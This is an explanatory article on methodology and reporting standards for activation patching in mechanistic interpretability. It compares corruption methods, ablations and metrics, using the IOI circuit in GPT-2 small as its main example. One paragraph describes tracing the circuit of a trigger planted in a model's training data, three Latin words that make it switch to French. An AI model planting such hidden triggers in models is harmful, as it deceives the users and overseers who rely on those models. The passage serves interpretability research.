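# Best practices and reporting standards for activation patching experiments

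## What is an activation patching experiment, and why does it need rules?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones during the run, and measures how the output changes. If replacing the activations of one small part moves the output most of the way from the second input's answer to the first's, that part carries information that the answer depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation,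 though different authors use these names for slightly different variants.

The outcome depends on the network and on the experimenter's decisions about which second input to use, which numbers to copy, and how to score the change. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic study of these decisions in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They found "little consensus" about them in the literature and showed that different decisions can make different parts of the same model look important. This is why researchers have been trying since 2023 to write down rules.

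### What there is to patch

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. Each layer contains two kinds of components, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one token assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from those with the most weight, which it is said to "attend" to. An MLP layer transforms the information already at each position, working on each position separately.

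Both sorts of component add their output to the vector they read from. Researchers call the resulting running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector at the input, $h_\ell$ is its state after layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP in layer $k$ added. Because the state is a sum, an experimenter can lift out a single term, say the contribution of one head, and put another in its place. Every later component then computes from the altered total.

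After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", the model gives "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Rome", whatever the logits of the other tokens.

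### Three runs and a score

The standard illustration uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations of the components under study.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
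3. **Patched run.** Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one from the clean run, let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and record the output.

The prompts differ only in the landmark. Components that respond to English grammar, or to the expectation that a place name comes next, have similar activations in both runs, so swapping them has little effect on the output. Swapping the activations of components that carry the landmark's identity, or something computed from it, can have a much larger effect. Patching can therefore show that the model uses the information in a component, whereas reading activations can show only that the information is present.

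To put a number on the result, experimenters commonly take the logit difference (LD), here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and scale it by the distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" 11, a difference of 4. The corrupted run gives "Paris" 10 and "Rome" 12, a difference of −2. Patching one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run gives "Paris" 13 and "Rome" 10.5, a difference of 2.5. The patching effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so this head's activation closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Another head, whose patch moves the difference only from −2 to −1.9, has an effect of about 0.02.

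On this scale, 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, but Barez and colleagues warn that scores can go well above 1 or below 0, especially when the denominator is small. If the clean difference were 0.3 and the corrupted difference 0.1, a patch that produced a difference of 0.9 would score 4. A reader who sees only the scaled effect cannot tell how far apart the two runs were.

The procedure above is called denoising because it copies clean activations into the corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, and it can give different results.

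### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about patching methods comes from one task and one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object; "John" is the subject and appears twice. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, it gave a higher logit to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56.

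A simple recipe solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that carries out the task, which implements roughly this recipe with 26 heads:

- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before.
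- *Induction heads* arrive at the same signal by another route. They attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first, relying on *previous token heads* that mark each token with the one before it.
- *S-inhibition heads* act at the end of the sentence. They pick up the duplication signal and turn the attention of the name movers away from "John".
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit for "Mary".
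- *Negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the cost of confident mistakes.

The model also has *backup name mover heads*, which mostly do the copying only when the experimenters disable the ordinary name movers. Disabling all the ordinary ones reduced the logit difference by just 5%.

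Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the most studied language model circuit in the literature, and methodologists use it as the nearest thing they have to a known answer. It is a slightly awkward benchmark because Wang and colleagues found it largely by path patching, a variant that changes only what one component passes to certain others. A new method that agrees with their circuit therefore agrees with an earlier patching experiment, and nobody has independent access to the true mechanism to check either result.

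### Exploring and confirming

Patching serves two purposes, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, separate as exploratory and confirmatory.

Exploratory patching generates hypotheses about which components might matter by patching them one at a time, sweeping over layers, heads or token positions. A sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, which requires little compute. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes sweeps over 30 pairs of IOI prompts that recovered the circuit in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, though the circuit was already known and could be used to check the results. Zhang and Nanda swept the same heads, corrupting the second mention of the subject, and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Using logit difference, they detected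 only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the whole circuit also takes path patching and considerable manual inspection.

Confirmatory patching starts from a hypothesis. The experimenter takes a proposed circuit, replaces the activations of everything outside it at once, and checks whether the behaviour survives. Replacing activations in order to remove their information is called ablation, and the usual score for the test is faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. In terms of logit difference,

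$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit alone}}}{LD_{\text{full model}}} \times 100\%$$

To test the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but not the information about which name repeats. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%.

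A circuit can score well and still leave out relevant parts of the model. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads, and its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they were proposing. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. When they disabled the same heads in the simpler circuit and the full model, the model kept working far better. They therefore added two tests. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both, and *minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of the completeness test.

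Advice that suits one mode can be wrong for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with prompts that differ in one narrow respect, so that the experimenter can see what each component tracks, but confirming a circuit with prompts that vary everything it is supposed to handle. Presenting a sweep as confirmation of a circuit skips a step, even if the sweep was done carefully.

### The choices behind every result

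Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit, and treat the metric as a further choice. The last row of the table below adds the prompts and the averaging, which they also tested.

| Choice | Common options | Wang and colleagues, testing the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
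| Type of component | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (the connection by which one component reads another's output), complete paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Activation from another prompt, dataset mean, zeros, noise | Mean over three-name sentences |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific ones |
| Direction | Damage the clean run, or restore the corrupted run | Damage the clean run |
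| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, accuracy, distance between whole output distributions | Logit difference |
| Prompts and averaging | Which words differ, how many prompts, whether to average before or after taking the ratio | 15 templates, averaging first |

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. These choices affect the results. When the team kept the IOI circuit and the task fixed but ablated edges instead of nodes, the median faithfulness rose from around the original 87% to well over 100%. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, so two papers that report "faithfulness" may have measured different things.

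### Advice on choosing and rules on disclosing

Best practices and reporting standards are two separate remedies. A *best practice* is advice on how to choose, such as preferring logit difference to probability. A *reporting standard* lists what a paper must disclose whatever its authors chose, such as the metric, the prompts and the noise level. An author can satisfy either without the other. Someone who corrupts prompts with random noise and states exactly how much has departed from the usual advice but reported well. Someone who uses carefully matched prompts but never releases them has followed the advice but reported poorly.

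Reporting standards should be easier to agree on, because researchers don't first have to settle which method is best. Other sciences have them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MIAME, a 2001 biology standard that lists the minimum a paper must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it.

Guidance on patching first focused on how to choose methods and has since moved towards what researchers should report. Zhang and Nanda posted their comparison of corruption methods and metrics in September 2023 and presented it at ICLR in 2024. Heimersheim and Nanda followed in April 2024 with a practical guide based mostly on their experience with the technique rather than on new experiments. In July 2024, Miller and colleagues declined to prescribe one correct ablation and asked researchers to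 "precisely describe their experimental procedure". In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025, published in the ICML proceedings in 2026), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treated a circuit as a statistical estimate and asked authors to report how much it changes when they resample the data.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed in *Position* that any interpretability paper making a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it. In June, Lan and colleagues called for shared guidelines that the research community would keep revising. No such standard is in force, and in November Barez and colleagues still listed established reporting practices among the things the field needs.

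## What should the corrupted prompt be?

Every patching score compares a patched run with another run, so the experimenter first has to decide how to produce that run. The aim is to remove the information that drives the behaviour without changing the rest of the computation, but no method does this exactly.

### Ways to remove information

Two methods change the input and let the model compute new activations from it. *Gaussian noise corruption* keeps the prompt's text but adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, which are the vectors that represent those tokens before the first layer. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to study how models recall facts. By convention, the noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, which is enough to overwhelm the original values.

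*Counterfactual corruption* replaces the key words with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda call their version symmetric token replacement (STR). They require the new words to have the same number of tokens as the originals, and they choose the words so that any corrupted prompt could also serve as a clean one.

Ablations leave the input alone and overwrite a component's activation directly. To see how they differ, it helps to split the activation on an input $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, does:

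$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the component's average activation over a reference dataset, and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on this input.

| Method | What the experimenter puts in | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Key embeddings plus random numbers | The identity of the key tokens, if the noise is strong enough | The other tokens |
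| Counterfactual replacement | Similar words | Whatever differs between the old words and the new | Grammar, topic and everything else the prompts share |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | Nothing from this component |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ | $\mu$ |
| Resample ablation | $\mu + \delta(x')$, from another prompt $x'$ | Whatever differs between $\delta(x)$ and $\delta(x')$ | $\mu$, and whatever the prompts share |
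| Optimal ablation | A learned constant | Both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | The constant that harms the model least |

Zero ablation is the crudest option. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value. There is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every input and later layers rely on that vector, zeroing the head can severely degrade the output even though the head carries nothing specific to the task. *Thinking Sparks!* accordingly treats a large drop in performance under zero ablation as evidence that the model depends on the head, not as a measure of the head's role in a mechanism.

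Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average of many natural activations may not be natural itself. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) describes it as a value "that no input produces". The average also depends on the dataset used to compute it. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, optimal ablation starts from the same average and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss on the task. Resample ablation uses an activation from a real prompt. This is the same operation as noising with a counterfactual prompt, so it also requires choosing a prompt.

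### Noise and replacement compared

Zhang and Nanda compared noise and replacement on several tasks. For factual recall, they tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and different answers. Meng and colleagues, using noise, had concluded that the model recalls facts in the MLPs of its early-middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP activations at that token in a sliding window of five adjacent layers. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. The noise peak was two to five times as high across the window sizes they tried, so the noise results alone make the case for a narrow band of fact-recalling layers look much stronger.

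The IOI experiments used GPT-2 small and 500 prompts. S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject ("John"), and IO is the indirect object ("Mary"). In the replacement condition, IO took the place of S2, so the sentence ended "Mary gave a bottle to" and the correct answer became "John". The noise condition added noise to the embedding of S2. Noise does not create a new correct answer, so the logit difference used the same two names in both conditions.

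The next table lists the heads that stood out, sorted by layer and head number, both counted from zero. KL divergence measures how much the whole output distribution differs from the clean run's.

| Metric | Detected under both | Only under replacement | Only under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability of the right name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
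| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

Noise and token replacement disagree under every metric. Under logit difference, they disagree only on one duplicate token head, 3.0. Under the other two metrics, noise misses an S-inhibition head (8.10) and the only name mover that replacement finds (9.9). Noise also gives head 0.10 the wrong sign. The head appears to hurt the model under noise, although Wang and colleagues classified it as a duplicate token head, a type that helps the model. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention from S2 back to S1 largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly.

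Noise did worse on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda first replaced the last two digits of the first year with 01 and, using logit difference, detected five heads, four of which earlier studies had found by more elaborate methods. With noise they detected eight heads, only three of which were among those five.

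Noise does not always make a behaviour look more localised than replacement does. Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J while it did arithmetic. Replacement gave a sharper peak than noise for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four, and the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda say explicitly that they do not claim the noise results are "illusory or overly inflated", but their results show that a single corruption method is an unreliable basis for judging how sharply a model localises a behaviour.

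### Why noise gives different answers

They propose that noise pushes the model *off distribution*, meaning that it produces internal activations unlike any that ordinary text produces, and the components that read them stop working as usual. They looked for signs of this in the name movers. On clean IOI prompts, these heads gave IO an average of 0.58 of their attention. Under replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 going to IO and 0.21 to S1.

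The split is ambiguous evidence, because a model that cannot tell which name repeats might well divide its attention between the two even when every component is working normally. In a more telling test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the logit difference to 1.04 under replacement but only to 0.49 under noise. The name movers' attention returned almost to normal under replacement but not under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that under noise the name movers also receive other corrupted information, which the S-inhibition heads cannot correct. They call the evidence tentative, and it comes from one small model.

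In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger in its training data. The trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. The team traced the circuit for the switch by adding noise to the trigger tokens, then repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with random common English words. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model produce degenerate text such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags.

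Most of the patching results still held. In the last layer's MLP, and in the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31, noise and neutral words gave results within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, however, restoring the clean residual stream at the last token recovered 1% of the trigger's effect under noise and 47% under neutral words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to read from the trigger positions, where noise leaves only badly damaged activations. The overall shape of the circuit was the same under both corruptions, but they would have led to different conclusions about where the signal first forms. Kulumba and colleagues recommend that future studies check their corruption against an alternative, which took 30 prompts in their case.

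### A patch traces only what differs

Researchers who choose replacement still have to decide what to replace. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which a model should complete with each leader's country. Patching between these prompts can find components that handle the leader's identity, but not those that respond to political leaders in general or to the expectation that the answer is a country. They also go through the possible corrupted prompts for the IOI sentence about John and Mary. The table adapts their table and adds the correct answer to each corrupted prompt.

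| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern | Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names |
| Repeat the other name | John and Mary … Mary | John | The name and the position of the indirect object |
| Exchange the names throughout | Mary and John … Mary | John | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
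| Break the repetition | John and Mary … Alice | None | What is specific to IOI, such as the fact that a name repeats |
| Three unrelated names | Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the components relevant to the task |

An author could describe any of these rows as "replacing the names". Zhang and Nanda's main experiments used the second row. They got very different results when they corrupted S1 and IO and left S2 unchanged. With logit difference as the metric, they now detected all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads. Adding noise to the same two tokens detected exactly the same heads.

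For this task, at least under logit difference, the choice of which words to corrupt matters more than the method of corrupting them. Switching from replacement to noise at S2 added one head, while moving the corruption from S2 to S1 and IO removed four heads and added two. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices of token wherever the task allows it.

A later result shows that the choice of corrupted prompt can determine which heads an experiment detects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their noising effects on IOI. With three unrelated names as the corrupted prompt, induction head 5.5 came second. With swapped names, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26, a cutoff chosen to match the number of heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Zhang and Nanda had detected head 5.5 with swapped names, but they used denoising and perhaps a swap from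 a different row of the table. Exchanging the names throughout the prompt leaves the repeated name in the same position, so patching can't detect heads that carry only that position. If a report mentions "swapped names" without printing an example, readers can't tell which swap was used.

Narrow changes reveal fewer of the components that matter, but they give more consistent results. The measured effect of patching one component can depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an upper bound on this dependence shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer together. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising had a correlation of 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three unrelated names.

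This helps explain why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompts for exploring and wide ones for confirming. When exploring, an experimenter can run several narrow corruptions in turn. Their example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words with random ones shows which components take part, while replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" shows which component depends on which word.

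When an experiment tests a proposed circuit, narrow prompts make the test too easy. The experimenter resamples everything outside the circuit, but the resampled activations still carry any information that the two prompts share. The circuit can then pass while relying on outside components that the experimenter never identified. Prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle prevent this.

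### When no matching prompt exists

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, and accept noise where the tokens cannot be aligned or no analogous word exists. The requirements for replacement exclude many prompts. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one Llama model, so its replacement must also take four. For the arithmetic task, they kept the numbers to 250 or below for addition and subtraction, and to 23 or below for multiplication, because the tokenizer breaks up larger integers. For the greater-than task, they discarded years that did not split into two-digit halves. A finding made by replacement applies to prompts that have a matching counterpart, and those may be simpler than the prompts people care about.

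Some researchers still corrupt prompts with noise, although Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had not been used much recently. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models judge their sources, applies noise at three times the embedding standard deviation to the tokens of an analyst's presentation. That passage would be hard to match token for token in a paired prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the same noise level on the subjects of factual prompts. The case for noise is weaker there, since Zhang and Nanda had already shown that experimenters can build paired prompts for factual recall.

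Researchers who corrupt the prompt with noise have to decide how much to use. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer. The clean and corrupted runs then perform almost equally well, which makes the scaled patching effect unreliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* deals with this by averaging over ten draws of noise and capping extreme scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

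Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. They measured how much the circuits overlapped with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits. The components identified as important changed as the noise grew, and the standard deviation of the overlap was largest relative to its mean near an amplitude of 0.2. They extracted the circuits with a fast gradient-based approximation to patching, which adds instability, so the sweep does not isolate the effect of noise on exact patching. But the results do undermine the practice of picking one amplitude by convention and reporting the resulting circuit as the model's. Méloux and colleagues argue that small and large amounts of noise test different things about the model, and they recommend sweeping the amplitude and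 reporting how the circuit changes.

Even "Gaussian noise" can refer to different operations. The two studies from 2026 set the noise at three times the embedding standard deviation, while the formula in Kulumba and colleagues *replaces* the embeddings with noise of one standard deviation. To repeat such an experiment, a reader needs to know the noise's amplitude and unit, whether the authors added the noise to the embeddings or replaced them with it, and how many draws they averaged.

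### Mixed states inside the patched run

Replacement ensures that both prompts are ordinary text, but the patched run may still not resemble a run on any text. Copying a head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run makes the residual stream a sum of one term computed from one sentence and many terms computed from another. Possibly no sentence would produce that total. Kulumba and colleagues found that patching clean MLP outputs into the corrupted run, one layer at a time, appeared to reduce the switch to French by 5 to 20% across most of the middle layers, and they attribute this puzzling result to the mixing of runs.

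Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such mixtures are hard to avoid. If the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough pairs, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three related techniques on real models, including adding the average difference between two classes to an activation, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

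Whether this matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless to many claims when it lies in directions that the later computation ignores. It becomes pernicious when it switches on a pathway that natural inputs never use. They give a toy example. One unit in a small network computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

Class A consists of the inputs $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B consists of $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit outputs 0 on all four. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this to the first B input gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit then outputs 0.5, every other unit in its layer outputs 0, and the network answers "A". An experimenter would count this as a success, although the network reached the answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

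It is harder to establish how often this happens in real language models, because nobody knows in advance which successes are genuine. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models of up to seven billion parameters and used them to validate a test. The test reruns the patched computation while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in natural runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the logit difference disappears. In the unmodified models, 0.0% of successful full patches lost more than a typical natural margin, for every model and task.

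That is good news for ordinary patching, but it may not carry over to patches of single heads. A full patch in these experiments replaces the entire residual stream at one token, so no vector at that point mixes activations from the two runs. The test also detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within range and only the combination was unnatural.

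Grant and colleagues recommend that experimenters report how far their interventions diverge from natural activations and try them in more than one context. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library that flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from typical values, adjusted for how much those values vary in each direction. The library labels a distant patch as pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small.

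Liu and Chen's results suggest caution with such labels. They tested how well various distances could identify the successes that ran through a planted pathway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model and task. Distance to the nearest natural activation often scored below chance because the misleading successes lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. The distance is still worth reporting because it takes little computation, but a small value is weak evidence that the model reached its answer in the usual way.

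## Which metrics should be reported, and why more than one?

A patched run of GPT-2 small ends in about 50,000 logits, which the experimenter has to reduce to a single number that measures how far the patch moved the output. Researchers commonly use five metrics for this. Each discards different information, so the same patch can look decisive by one metric and negligible by another.

### What each metric measures

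| Metric | Definition | What moves it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Logit of the right answer minus logit of a chosen wrong answer | The standing of the two answers relative to each other | All other tokens, and anything that shifts both answers equally |
| Log probability | Natural logarithm of the right answer's probability | The right answer's standing against every other token | Further gains once the answer is nearly certain |
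| Probability | The right answer's share of the whole distribution | The same, but most strongly when the probability is near one half | Most changes near 0 and 1 |
| Rank or accuracy | The right answer's place in the ordering, or how often it comes first | Overtaking another token | Every change that overtakes nothing |
| KL divergence | Distance of the whole output distribution from the clean run's | Any change to any token's probability | Whether the change helped or hurt the right answer |

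Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Zhang and Nanda define the patching effect under this metric as the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

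Logit difference suits the additive residual stream because each component's vector adds a fixed amount to this metric, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the IOI logit difference regardless of the other components, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how probable "Mary" already was.

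The subtraction also removes effects common to both answers. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. It helps the model complete the sentence about John and Mary but doesn't help it choose between them. Zhang and Nanda point out that logit difference excludes such a head, whereas the probability of "Mary", or the logit of "Mary" alone, can make it look important.

Some tasks have more than one correct token. In the greater-than task, any two-digit number above the starting year is correct, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used a *probability difference*, which is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. Zhang and Nanda also defined a logit difference for this task, as the sum of the logits above the starting year minus the sum of those below. For a war that began in 1745, the first sum has 54 logits and the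 second has 45, so adding 1 to every logit raises the score by 9 even though the model's output probabilities don't change. Averaging the logits on each side would avoid this problem. Researchers who use logit difference with several correct answers therefore need to state how they combined the logits.

Answers longer than one token require log probabilities. An experimenter can sum them over each answer's tokens and subtract one answer's total from the other's. For single-token answers, the result equals the logit difference.

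### The same patch on different scales

If a model chooses between only two answers, the probability of the right one depends only on the logit difference:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-LD}}$$

The next table applies the same patch, which adds 2 to the logit difference, from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −4.02 to −2.13 | Wrong, still wrong |
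| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | −1.31 to −0.31 | Wrong, now right |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 to 0.99 | −0.05 to −0.01 | Right, still right |

The patch raises probability by 10, 46 and 4 percentage points in the three rows. Log probability registers most of the gain in the first row and almost none in the last, an effect that Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation. Accuracy changes only in the middle row.

These distortions matter most in a sweep, which compares components with one another. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability jumps, and after that layer the log probability levels off. The rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 and barely changes at other layers. A reader who saw only the probabilities or the ranks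 could conclude that one or two layers account for nearly all of the effect.

Accuracy is more suitable for confirming a circuit, because the question is then close to whether the model still gets the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of metric to matter less in this case, because a good circuit should do well on all of them.

### How the metric changes a finding

Meng and colleagues used probability as the metric and noise as the corruption when they concluded that models recall facts at the last subject token. To test how much the metric matters, Zhang and Nanda extended their own factual-recall experiment from that token to every position, still patching five adjacent layers at a time. They added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

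| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly dominates under both corruptions when measured by probability, but by logit difference it is only slightly ahead under replacement and falls behind under noise. The pattern held for other window sizes, and Zhang and Nanda also found that probability favoured the last subject token in the larger model GPT-J. Probability's exponential scale is a plausible reason, since it magnifies the effect of any patch that brings the right answer close to the top. Whatever the reason, these data support a special role for the last subject token much more strongly by probability than by logit difference.

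The metrics disagreed in a different way on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation with the name of a function's argument. Zhang and Nanda patched each head at each position, using token replacement. Logit difference picked out seven combinations of head and position, KL divergence three and probability two. All three metrics picked out heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position, and every metric also did so when they used noise instead. Earlier researchers had identified these as the heads that move the argument's name to where the model outputs it. The metrics disagreed about the other combinations, including all those at the position of the argument's name.

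### Why probability missed a negative head

When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the subject in IOI, probability was the only metric that missed 11.10, one of GPT-2 small's two negative name mover heads. The numbers show how it escaped:

1. In the corrupted run, the model gave the original indirect object an average probability of only about 0.03.
2. The patching effect is the patched probability minus this 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so no patch could score lower than −0.03.
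3. Over all heads, the mean effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015. At Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations from the mean, a negative head had to score −0.027 or less.
4. To score that low, a head had to push the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less.
5. Head 11.10 scored −0.022. It removed nearly three quarters of the probability that was left, and its effect still fell within the normal range.

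The result depends on the corrupted probability, as this argument predicts. With noise, the corrupted run gave the indirect object a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and the probability metric detected both heads. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the indirect object's probability was 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither head, although logit difference still could.

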